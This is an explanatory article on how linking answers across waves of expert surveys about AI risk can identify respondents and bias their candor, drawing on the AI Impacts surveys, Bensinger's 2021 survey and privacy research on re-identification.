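# Anonymity, identifiability and candor in repeated surveys of small expert communities

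## Why linked answers are hard to keep anonymous in a small field

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence ask researchers and other specialists about things nobody can yet measure, such as the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Survey teams often repeat these surveys to see how opinion is changing, and each round is called a wave. A repeated cross-section surveys new people in each wave, while a panel returns to the same people. A panel can show more than a cross-section only if someone joins each person's answers from different waves into a single record, which is called linkage.

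In a field of a few thousand people, many of whom know one another, linking a person's answers across surveys can reveal who they are, even without a name. Experts who expect this may give less candid estimates or decline to answer.

### What an average hides

Suppose 1,000 experts give an average risk estimate of 10%, and two years later another survey of 1,000 gives 15%. Everyone may have gone up by five points, or nobody may have changed their mind, and 400 members who also averaged 10% could have left the field and been replaced by 400 newcomers who average 22.5%. It is impossible to tell which happened from the two averages alone. An average can also stay flat when half the field goes up ten points and the other half comes down ten.

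AI safety has had turnover on this scale. Organizations in the field employed roughly 400 full-time-equivalent staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. These counts are rough and omit academics who work on the same problems under another label. If they are even approximately right, well over half of the 2025 positions were new.

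Linking answers also makes estimates of change more precise, because people tend to differ more from each other than from their earlier selves. If answers in two waves correlate at 0.7, a panel of 300 measures the average change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,000 each.

### Anonymous, confidential, pseudonymous

In research ethics guidance, a survey is anonymous only if nobody, including the researcher, can tell who gave an answer, so leaving out names is not always enough. A survey is confidential if the researcher can tell but promises not to reveal it. The University of Maine's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* says a survey cannot be both. It also says not to call a survey anonymous if it collects facts that together are likely to identify someone, such as occupation and years in that occupation when the sample is small. Clark University's *anonymous vs confidential* is stricter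 and does not count data as anonymous if there is a reasonable probability that someone could guess who answered. Claremont McKenna College's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* describes a hypothetical online survey of the college's professors in which gender, age band, ethnicity and department together point to one woman who thought she was anonymous.

A pseudonymous survey replaces each name with a lasting code, but this does not make the panel anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which issues guidance on EU privacy law, says that coded data remain personal data if additional information can link them back to an individual, even when another party keeps that information. The board's newer draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026), gives more weight to who has the data. The same file can be personal data for the survey team that holds the key and anonymous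 for an independent analyst with no realistic means of identifying anyone in it.

One concern in an expert survey is that colleagues could identify respondents. The EDPB lists colleagues among those who may be able to identify a person, because they know things that the file doesn't contain. It also cautions against relying on a supposed lack of motive to identify someone, which is hard to demonstrate and can change.

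### Sorting 3,000 people into cells

Linked answers can reveal who a respondent is through quasi-identifiers, which are facts such as employer or length of service that identify nobody alone but may do so in combination. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) is the standard demonstration. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which included names, ZIP codes, birth dates and genders. Health agencies were releasing hospital data with the same fields except names. From 1990 census figures, she estimated that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) found only 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census, and could not explain the difference from Sweeney's estimate.

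Now take an invented field of 3,000 people, and sort them by 40 employers, 10 tenure bands and 4 roles. That makes 1,600 cells, or just under two people per cell on average. If each person is equally likely to land in any cell, some cells will be empty and others will hold several people. Golle proves the formula for this situation: with $n$ people and $N$ cells, the expected number who are alone in theirs is

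$$n\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If 3,000 people were spread at random across 1,600 equally likely cells, about 460 of them (15%) would be expected to be alone in their cell. Dividing each cell by five regions would make 8,000 cells and raise that number to about 2,060 (69%).

The other 85% in the coarser sort are not well hidden either. About 96% of the field is in a cell of five people or fewer, so a colleague who can use other information to rule out three or four candidates can identify the respondent. Even a cell with several people does not protect its members if they all gave the same answer.

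Employers vary greatly in size, which changes who bears the risk. The table below applies the same formula within each employer, assuming that four employers have 480 staff each and the other 36 have 30 each, for the same total of 3,000 people. It also includes rows for a staff of 75, the size of every employer if all were equal, and a staff of nine, roughly the average for technical AI safety organizations in the 2025 count.

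| Staff at the employer | Alone on tenure and role | Alone on tenure, role and region |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | almost nobody | 9% |
| 75 | 15% | 69% |
| 30 | 48% | 86% |
| 9 | 82% | 96% |

Across the whole field with unequal employers, 17% of people are unique without region and 37% with it, compared with 15% and 69% when employers are equal in size, so inequality can raise or lower the average. In US data, it lowers it. Hayes (2014), writing in *American Scientist*, spread the population evenly over ZIP codes and birth dates and calculated that 87% were unique. Golle counted people where they actually live and found 63%, because people in crowded places are more likely to match someone else. Inequality does reliably shift exposure onto the staff of small employers. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so those few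 people can prevent the whole file from counting as anonymous.

The percentages are illustrations, not estimates for any real field. People are also unevenly spread across tenure bands and roles, and a nine-person organization probably has one office, in which case region adds nothing once the employer is known. Mulder (2014), in *Ensuring anonymity in survey panel research*, notes that, in general, a fact isolates more people when its values are evenly spread and independent of the other facts.

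### How sure an outsider can be

A person whose record is unique in a survey file may share the same profile with people outside it, so somebody who finds a record that fits a person he knows may be looking at a stranger's answers. This uncertainty gives strong protection in a survey of the general public. Mulder examined 10,997 current and former members of the LISS panel, which surveys Dutch households every month. Of those with complete data, 80% had a combination of year of birth, gender, occupation, profession, field of education and income band that was unique in the file. Yet an outsider who did not know whether his target belonged to the panel would be right about a match only 0.2% of the time.

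That second figure comes from a formula by Skinner and Elliot:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{n_1\pi}{n_1\pi+2(1-\pi)n_2}.$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of unique records, $n_2$ is the number of pairs that share a profile, and $\pi$ is the share of the population in the file. Suppose 1,000 people from the invented field answer a survey, so that $\pi$ is one third. With 1,600 cells, we expect about 535 unique records and 167 pairs, and a match is right 44% of the time. Adding region raises this to 80%. The Dutch panel was protected because it was a tiny sample of a large country, and an expert survey lacks that protection.

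If the outsider knows that the target took part, a single accurate match must be the target's record. According to Mulder, the outsider can know this when the file covers a very large share of the population, when membership is easy to find out, or when respondents mention that they took part. He thought the first two were unlikely for survey panels and the third fairly rare. All three are common in a small expert field, where a survey team may invite nearly everyone who qualifies and respondents talk about the survey with colleagues.

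The outsider can also easily get a list of candidates. *De-identifying a public use microdata file* describes how to build a register of Canadian doctors or lawyers from the membership lists that their professional associations publish. Staff pages serve the same purpose for research institutes.

### What each further wave adds

Everything so far concerns a single wave. El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues (2011), in *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics*, measured how uniqueness grows over time, using health insurance records of 928,708 people in Montreal. Almost nobody was unique by postal code alone in a single year, but 17.4% were unique by their sequence of postal codes over two years, 35% over five and about 43% over eleven. Some 48% of the population never moved in those eleven years, so most of the uniqueness must come from people who did. The steepest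 rise came early, which is bad news for panels because every panel has at least two waves.

A job change has the same effect here as the house move. If 300 of the 3,000 invented experts switch employers between two waves, there are 1,560 possible pairs of old and new employer. About 83% of the movers would be the only one with their pair, even before anyone looks at tenure, role or region, and their former colleagues would know where they went.

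Repetition can also expose facts that the survey team deliberately left out. The LISS panel withheld month of birth but gave each member's age in every monthly file. Mulder looked for the months in which each member's age went up, and so narrowed the birthday to a single month for 18% of members and to two months for another 80%.

Linked estimates can also identify an expert. If experts answer with one of twelve round numbers, three waves allow 1,728 different sequences, more than the 1,600 combinations of employer, tenure and role. The effective number is much smaller, because answers cluster on a few numbers and many people give the same answer each time. But someone who went from 2% to 30% to 10% is probably the only one who did.

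Some experts also state their estimates in public. Anyone who has heard a researcher say on a podcast that her estimate went from 5% to 20% last year can look for that sequence in the file. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) observes that re-identification (identifying the person behind a nameless record) is easy when the facts that make a person unique are easy to find online, and that further matching facts raise confidence in the match. Her estimate was already public, but a match would also expose the rest of her record, which might include her opinion of her employer's safety work.

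Removing names does not prevent people from being identified by their linked answers. Withholding results for small groups protects the published tables but not the linked file used to produce them, and free-text answers alone can identify the people who wrote them.

### Belief and candor bias

People who think that others may recognize them have a reason to adjust what they say. Call the estimate a person reports $r$, the estimate she believes $b$, and her candor bias $c$, meaning the difference between report and belief that comes from concern about who will see the answer. Then

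$$r=b+c,$$

and between two waves

$$r_2-r_1=(b_2-b_1)+(c_2-c_1).$$

A researcher at an AI company who believes the risk is 20% might report 12% because she is wary of her employer, a candor bias of −8 points. If her belief rises to 28% and she is just as wary, she reports 20%. Both reports are too low, but they show the correct eight-point rise because a constant bias cancels out. This is an advantage of following the same people over time.

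Now suppose that she still believes 20% in the second wave, but has left the company and can speak freely, so she reports 20%. Her record again shows 12% followed by 20%, and an analyst can't tell from those two numbers that this time her belief did not change. The bias can also be upward, for instance if someone joins an organization where a low estimate would be awkward and reports more than she believes.

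The model is crude in at least two respects. First, shading may be proportional. A person who always reports half of what she believes shows a change of 10 points when her belief goes from 20% to 40%, so the bias cancels in ratios but not in percentage-point differences. Second, someone who refuses to answer has no $r$, and refusal may well matter as much as shading. El Emam and colleagues cite a study in which 86% of respondents were comfortable with a health research database that could not identify anyone, and 35% with one that could. That study concerned medical records, though, so it is only weak evidence of how AI experts report probabilities.

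To separate changed beliefs from changed candor, an analyst would start by comparing people who switched employers with people who stayed. This requires a linked record that includes both the old and new employers, and in the invented field those two facts alone singled out 83% of the people who moved.

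## The 2019 recontact of AI researchers first surveyed in 2016

In the spring of 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, when machines would be able to do everything that people do. They received 352 responses. In 2019, a team that included some of the same researchers wrote to all 352 people again. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* that they knew of no earlier AI forecasting survey that had recontacted its respondents. Forty-nine people forecast the same thing in both years, which is too small a sample to detect anything but a large change in their views.

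### From 352 people to 49 pairs

| | People | Share of the 352 |
|---|---|---|
| Responded in 2016 | 352 | 100% |
| Replied in 2019 | 84 | 24% |
| Rated AI's long-run impact both times | 68 | 19% |
| Gave usable forecasts of high-level machine intelligence both times | 49 | 14% |
| Gave usable forecasts of specific milestones both times | 41 | 12% |

Most of the loss came from people who didn't reply. The team also invited 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences, and 20% of them responded, so earlier participants were only slightly more likely to answer. If every further wave kept 24%, about 20 people would remain in the third and about five in the fourth. Those numbers are probably too low, since people who have replied twice are more likely than average to reply again.

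The 352 respondents were a minority of the authors invited in 2016. AI Impacts, the research group that now runs the survey series, defends it in an *FAQ* that describes the 2016 response rate as somewhat higher than the 15% of 2023. If the 2016 rate was 20%, the 49 pairs represent about 3% of the original invitations.

Zhang and colleagues do not break down the fall from 84 replies to 49 pairs. Failed matching can't explain much of it, because they matched at least 68 people on the impact question. Skipped questions probably explain more. Among the new respondents, 214 of 524 left the forecasting questions blank and another 14 gave unusable answers. Random assignment may also have reduced the number of pairs. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some respondents in this survey series get a question about machines that can do every task, and others get one about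 the automation of all occupations. Anyone who received only the occupations question in 2016 had no forecast to compare.

The 2016 respondents who answered the second survey were also less likely to have an undergraduate degree from Asia (14%) than those who did not answer (29%). Researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates in both surveys, so losing them would push the panel's forecast later. The panel's 2016 forecast was 2062, four years later than the full 2016 sample's, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The difference in education was no longer statistically significant once the team controlled for other background factors.

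### What the 49 forecast

The panel answered the 2016 question again, which defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. New respondents in 2019 were asked about an easier target, machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person in the job.

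In the question's fixed-years framing, 22 panel members gave the probability that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the other 27 gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter and a scale parameter, to each person's three answers. The group's forecast is the gamma distribution with the median shape and scale. Its probability reached 50% in 2062 based on the 2016 answers and in 2076 based on the 2019 answers.

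This 14-year shift was not statistically significant. The team used randomization tests, which shuffle the year labels many times and count how often a gap as large as the observed one appears by chance. The p-value was 0.10 for the area between the two curves (the Wasserstein metric) and 0.11 for the largest vertical distance between them (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic).

The two framings gave different results. In the fixed-years group, the average probability of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%. The 40 years ended three years later in the second survey, so unchanged beliefs should have produced a slightly higher number. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date from about 2063 to 2059. A signed-rank test, which compares each person's answers with their earlier ones, gave p-values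 of 0.026 for fixed years and 0.86 for fixed probabilities. Doubling the smaller one to allow for two tests gives 0.051. The later date for the whole panel therefore seems to come from the 22 people in the fixed-years group, and even for them the evidence is borderline.

Zhang and colleagues write that the panel's small size makes it difficult to test for changes within respondents, and they recommend following larger samples for longer than three years. They do not report how many of the 49 respondents moved their forecasts later, moved them earlier or left them unchanged. The forecasts are now of historical interest because both waves predate ChatGPT.

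### What the team knew about its respondents

Neither the paper nor its supplement explains how the team matched the records or what it promised respondents in either year. The University of Pennsylvania's ethics board exempted the 2019 study from review, which doesn't settle either point.

The survey could have been confidential but not anonymous, since the team had to be able to identify respondents. Someone must have kept the contact details of the 352 people to write to them again. The team also had to know who had replied in 2019, because it compared the 2016 respondents who replied with those who did not, by gender, citation count, start of PhD and country of undergraduate degree.

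The team also had to keep a record of which questions each person had received. In the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a member of the team wrote that returning respondents got exactly the questions they had answered in 2016, including those about milestones (specific achievements, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant). According to the supplement, this was true of the questions about high-level machine intelligence but not of those about milestones. The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when somebody would achieve it and make it public. The time windows also changed, from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10. As a result, the team could not directly compare the 30 pairs of milestone forecasts in the fixed-years framing, even though it had successfully linked the respondents.

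The supplement also contains small cells, meaning published groups so small that their figures reveal something about one member. Returning respondents got up to three of 18 milestones each, in one of two framings, which divided the 41 people into very small groups. Ten combinations of milestone and framing contain a single person, and the tables give summary figures for each combination in both years. For example, only one panel member forecast when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller, and the tables show that this person put the 50% point 50 years away in 2016 and 70 years away in 2019. That person probably wouldn't mind having this known, but a table of extinction estimates with the same layout, split by employer, would reveal one person's change of mind on a much more sensitive subject.

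### How small a change 49 people can show

Suppose that estimates have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each wave and that a person's two answers correlate at $r$. The variance of one person's change is

$$\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2r\sigma^2=2\sigma^2(1-r),$$

so the average change among $n$ linked people has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)/n$. If nobody can link the answers, the analyst has to treat the waves as separate samples, and the variance is $2\sigma^2/n$.

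The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a study would find with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. It is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true change has to lie another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of estimates to clear the bar. For linked answers,

$$\text{minimum detectable change}\approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}.$$

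With 49 people and an assumed correlation of 0.6, this is $0.36\sigma$, compared with $0.57\sigma$ without linkage. The table gives the same calculation, in units of $\sigma$, for other correlations, for all 84 people who replied and for the full 352.

| People | Unlinked | $r=0.4$ | $r=0.6$ | $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 84 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 352 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

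If estimates of catastrophic risk have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a survey can detect an average change of about 7 points with 49 people whose answers are linked across waves, or about 11 points with 49 unlinked people in each wave. Detecting a change of 5 points would take about 100 linked people, or 250 unlinked people in each wave. The standard deviation is also an assumption, and the formula works better for probabilities than for dates, because a few extreme dates can largely determine the standard deviation. In 2016, 27 panel members estimated the wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. A few gave enormous numbers, so the mean was 453 years while the median was only 47.

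Answers to the impact question suggest that a correlation of 0.6 may be optimistic, at least for answers three years apart. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" (scored as 2) to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" (scored as −2). The 68 people who answered twice had an average score of 0.48 in 2016, with a standard error of 0.086, and an average change of −0.006, with a standard error of 0.092. Multiplying each standard error by $\sqrt{68}$ gives a standard deviation of 0.71 for the 2016 scores and 0.76 for individual changes. If scores were equally spread out in 2019, the correlation was about 0.43. This is a rough estimate from one question and one small group, and wrong matches would also lower the correlation because they pair the answers of two different people.

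A panel can be less precise than an ordinary repeated survey if it loses enough people. On the same question, Zhang and colleagues compared all respondents in 2016 with all respondents in 2019 and found that the average score rose by 0.09, with a standard error of 0.051, a little over half that of the panel. Linking responses with a correlation of 0.43 improves precision as much as making the sample about 1.75 times as large, but the full samples were more than five times as large as the panel. The panel does provide a check on who changed. The average score of its 68 members hardly moved, so the small rise in the full samples, if real, may have come from newcomers or from the different definition they saw. The panel can't settle this, because its 95% confidence interval, from −0.19 to 0.18, includes a rise of 0.09.

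Comparing groups within a panel is harder still. Suppose that 10 of the 49 work at AI companies and 39 do not, and that an analyst wants to know whether company staff changed their minds by a different amount. If $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of individual changes, the smallest detectable difference is

$$2.8\,\sigma_d\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{39}}\approx 0.99\,\sigma_d.$$

Under the earlier assumptions, the study could reliably detect a difference only if company staff moved about 18 percentage points more than everyone else. In the sample of new respondents, 35% worked in industry. If the panel had the same share, that would be 17 people, and the detectable difference would still be $0.84\sigma_d$.

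Precision depends mostly on how many people answer, so a small field helps very little, even though a modest sample can cover much of it. When a sample covers a fraction $f$ of a finite population, its standard errors are multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-f}$. If those 49 people were a tenth of a field of 490, the factor would be 0.95, and the minimum detectable change would fall only from $0.36\sigma$ to $0.34\sigma$. Even covering half the field would reduce it by only 29%. Sampling a tenth of a field doesn't hide people very well either. In the invented field of 3,000 people from the previous section, if 300 answered, an outsider who matched a target to a unique record by employer, tenure and role would still be right 37% of the time, compared with 44% if 1,000 answered.

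### Later surveys in the series

AI Impacts did try to build a larger panel. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a repeat of the 2016 survey that reached about 4,271 authors and got 738 responses, or 17%. AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the one by Zhang and colleagues, to form a "matched panel", and gave returning participants the same questions as before. Those two surveys had 876 respondents in total, not counting the second replies of the 84. If 24% of them had replied again, the panel would have had about 210 members before exclusions, enough to cut the minimum detectable change to half that of a panel of 49. AI Impacts doesn't report the number of matched respondents or any matched results, and none appear to have been published since.

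The 2022 survey also reused contact details from earlier surveys. AI Impacts found email addresses in conference papers and other public sources, in its own 2016 records, and in those of Zhang and colleagues. A panel needs such records, but respondents may not expect one team to share them with another unless someone told them at the start.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, after the team expanded from two publication venues to six to get a larger sample. The aggregate 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. (Zhang and colleagues give 2058 for 2016 because they combined the individual curves differently.) ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022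 and 2023 surveys, and Grace and colleagues found no notable effect of adding the four venues. Many researchers plausibly changed their minds, but the survey cannot show how many because it was cross-sectional.

The 2023 results show why a panel study has to record which framing each person received. That year, the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point 17 years away and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. Someone who got one framing in the first wave and the other in the second could seem to have changed their mind dramatically when only the framing was different.

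Like its predecessors, the 2023 survey did not hide respondents' identities from the team that ran it. According to AI Impacts, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers individually, sent many reminders and paid about 2,000 people $50 each. It also looked up background details of people who had not responded, which required knowing who had. Payment and reminders raise response rates, which a panel badly needs, but they require a list of names. A team can store that list separately from the answers, but it must keep some way to match names to answers if it wants to link them to the next wave.

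AI Impacts released anonymized data from both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes Tom Adamczewski's open-source code for analyzing the 2023 data. Public data let outsiders check the results, as in this reanalysis, but also search for people they know. The page on the 2022 survey thanks roughly 245 participants by name, about a third of all respondents, presumably with their permission. Anyone looking for one of these people in the 2022 data already knows that they took part, which makes a match far more reliable. The risk of identification depends on how many background facts the data contain, and linking several waves would increase it.

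Participation sometimes also becomes public through the press. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven said that he took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it because he thought the survey emphasized baseless speculation about extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers.

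None of the three mentioned a fear that someone would recognize their answers. Their reasons still matter for a panel, because people who dislike the questions may be the least likely to return. If they also give low risk estimates, their departure alone will raise the panel's average estimate. An analyst can correct for this by comparing only people who answered both times, but the result describes only people willing to return. AI Impacts thinks that few people refuse because of their opinions. An informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of nonrespondents, which AI Impacts considers too high. It also notes that 95% of people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. This is reassuring about a single wave but doesn't show how many of them would answer another.

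### Philosophers who answer in public

The PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020, instead let respondents publish their answers under their own names. Anyone can compare the answers of a philosopher who did so both times, without a confidential list or a promise from the survey team. This would suit some AI experts, particularly those who already state their estimates in public. It would suit others badly, because employers rarely mind a philosopher's view on free will but might mind an employee's estimate of the chance that the company's product causes a catastrophe. Public answers can also expose people who chose to stay private. If only two respondents share the same employer, tenure and role, and one publishes her answers, anyone with the anonymized records can tell which one belongs to the other.

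## The 2021 survey of staff at AI risk organizations

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed people who study AI risk for a living. They are a much smaller group than the machine learning authors in the AI Impacts surveys, most of whom do not work on AI risk. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers tended to give high estimates of the risk. He reached about 117 people, and 44 (38%) replied.

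He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked a representative at each of five other organizations to pass the survey on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI questions. The five were OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The 117 figure is approximate because some representatives could only estimate how many suitable people had seen the survey.

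Bensinger gave the wording of the questions in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a post that invited readers to guess the results before he published them. Question 1 asked how likely it was that humanity doing too little technical AI safety research would make the overall value of the future "drastically less" than it might have been. Question 2 asked how likely the same loss was as a result of AI systems failing to do, or to optimize for, what their deployers wanted or intended. A note on question 1 told respondents to imagine a world that made a huge effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working on safety for 200 years before advanced AI arrived. Someone who thought even this effort might fail could therefore give a lower answer to question 1 than to question 2.

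Respondents could also tick boxes for the kind of research they did, write comments and name their employer. Of the 44, 17 left the employer field blank, some perhaps because they had no employer. Before publishing a spreadsheet of the individual answers, Bensinger removed names, standardized the spelling of employers and shuffled the rows, since rows in order of arrival could help someone identify a colleague's answers if they knew when that colleague had replied. The survey was not strictly anonymous, because the original responses included names.

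### Estimates by employer

| Employer given | People | Question 1, mean | Question 1, median | Question 2, mean | Question 2, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Another organization | 22 | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 33% | – | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 44 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

(Bensinger did not give the 33%, which follows from the other averages by subtraction.)

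As a group, the five people who named MIRI gave far higher estimates than the other respondents. Without them, the overall averages would be about five points lower, at 25% and 35%. OpenAI staff averaged 21% on question 2, which may reflect what they believed or some caution about their employer. Nobody named DeepMind, so either nobody there replied or those who did preferred not to say where they worked.

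The 17 people who left the employer field blank averaged 45% on question 2, and the 27 who named an employer averaged 37%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that people with high estimates prefer to hide their employer. The gap is larger if MIRI staff are excluded, because those who named another organization averaged 28%.

Many respondents commented that their numbers were unstable, or that they might answer differently after more thought. This is a problem for any survey that questions the same group repeatedly, because some people would change their answers between waves without having learned anything new.

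### A survey with lower estimates nine months earlier

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a longer survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 replies (56%). Respondents' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI had a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%.

The difference in questions should have moved the numbers in the opposite direction. Bensinger's question 2 covered only AI systems that do not do what their deployers intend, while *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also counted deliberate misuse and wars that AI makes possible. It defined a catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would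 have prevented had someone built it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in the instructions, and that they did not know how respondents had interpreted them.

The phrase "drastically less" in Bensinger's survey was also open to interpretation. He later wrote that he would count the loss of 10% of the future's potential as drastic, while the philosopher Toby Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for the loss of most of it. Respondents who shared Bensinger's reading would tend to give higher estimates. Some people in the 2020 survey may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, a narrower outcome.

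Bensinger's survey let people type any probability, whereas the 2020 survey offered 33 options, listed lowest first. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger thought that so many low options would make low answers seem normal, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

The two surveys also differed in who replied. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey (19%), but only 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey (2%). If MIRI's share of the 27 had also been 1 in 43, the group's average on question 2 would have been 29% instead of 37%, fairly close to the 2020 average of 23%. But MIRI's share can't explain the difference in medians, because the median among the 22 people who named other organizations was still 26%, compared with 10% in 2020. The wording and the answer options are more plausible reasons for that difference.

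Chance probably can't explain the whole 17-percentage-point gap between the two means. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points.

Comparing the same people's answers across the two surveys could separate some of these explanations, but no one seems to have done so. Both surveys went to people at MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so some people probably answered both. If they gave higher numbers the second time, the cause would have to be the questions, the person asking or a change of mind, rather than a change in who replied.

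The 2020 survey asked respondents whether they had changed their minds about a scenario in which a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. 69% said they now thought it less likely than in their first year in the field. This approach needs no names or codes, but it depends on people remembering what they used to believe. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that some may have lowered their estimate only because they had come to expect a different catastrophe first.

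### The influence of the survey's author

Bensinger warned that he might have influenced the answers. Respondents may have known that he worked at MIRI and put a high probability on AI risk. Some had probably also followed the online discussion that led to the survey, in which he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would answer above 10% on a question much like question 1. They might have taken his number as a starting point or wanted to please him. He also received the names, so he would know which respondents disagreed with him.

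The results are some evidence against a large effect. Of the 19 respondents who best fitted the group in his prediction, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on question 1, well short of the 80% he predicted. Among technical safety researchers alone, 10 of 15 did. If respondents had mainly wanted to agree with him, more of them would probably have given answers above 10%. But the results don't show how the same people would have answered a survey run by a stranger.

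He also checked whether his MIRI colleagues had been especially willing to reply. MIRI staff were about 15% of the people he invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a small difference. This comparison misses any MIRI staff who replied but left the employer field blank.

A survey's author can also affect who takes part. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, who declined the AI Impacts survey, thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. Bensinger's invitees already worked on AI risk, so fewer of them would have objected on those grounds. A survey on the same subject by someone known to doubt the risk might well attract different replies.

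Some respondents may instead have felt pressure to give low estimates. One participant in the 2020 survey later wrote that they had felt uneasy about giving high estimates, which might make the field look odd, but gave them anyway. Bensinger suspected that people with high estimates were less willing to state them publicly because they might sound like cranks, cause panic or have to defend their numbers at length. That would explain why his survey's results were higher than most estimates people had published under their own names.

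A reader objected that three earlier surveys had also left names out of their results and had still found lower estimates than Bensinger's. The objection is fair, although two of the three covered quite different groups of people. None of these comparisons can measure candor bias, because the respondents and questions differed as well as the degree of privacy.

### What an average of five reveals

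The group of five from MIRI is a small cell, and its average is easy to take apart. Suppose that a survey publishes only the mean of five colleagues' estimates, which is 30%. The five answers must add up to 150. If four of the five compare notes and find that they answered 10, 20, 30 and 50%, the fifth person must have answered 40%. In general,

$$x_5=5\bar{x}-(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4).$$

Rounding helps only a little. If the survey team rounds the mean of a five-person group to the nearest whole percentage point, four members who pool their answers can still work out the fifth to within 2.5 points. One member alone can subtract her answer from the group's total and find the average of the other four.

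Published summary figures can sometimes reveal limits on individual answers even if respondents don't share theirs with each other. On question 2, the five people in the MIRI group had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%. Their answers therefore add up to 400, and the middle one is 70. The two above it can't add up to more than 200, so the two below it must add up to at least 130. Neither of those can exceed 70, so neither can be under 60. The published mean and median thus show that all five people answered at least 60%, or about 57% if both figures were rounded.

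In this case the calculation reveals nothing new, because Bensinger's spreadsheet and chart already showed individual answers by employer. The five respondents who named MIRI were protected mostly by uncertainty about who they were. Bensinger had invited 17 people at MIRI, so a reader who knew nothing else would have a 1 in 17 chance of matching a given row to the right invitee. A reader who knew which five had replied and named MIRI would have a 1 in 5 chance before using any other clue.

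The published comments give further clues to respondents' identities because they show how people reason and write. People with higher estimates tended to write more substantive comments, so they were more likely to have left such clues.

Reporting the range of answers to a survey can reveal what individual respondents said. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had not made their full paper on the 2020 survey public, but the Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarized it and reported that individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%. Each of those figures may be one person's exact answer, and anyone who has heard a colleague call catastrophe certain would have a good idea of who answered 100%.

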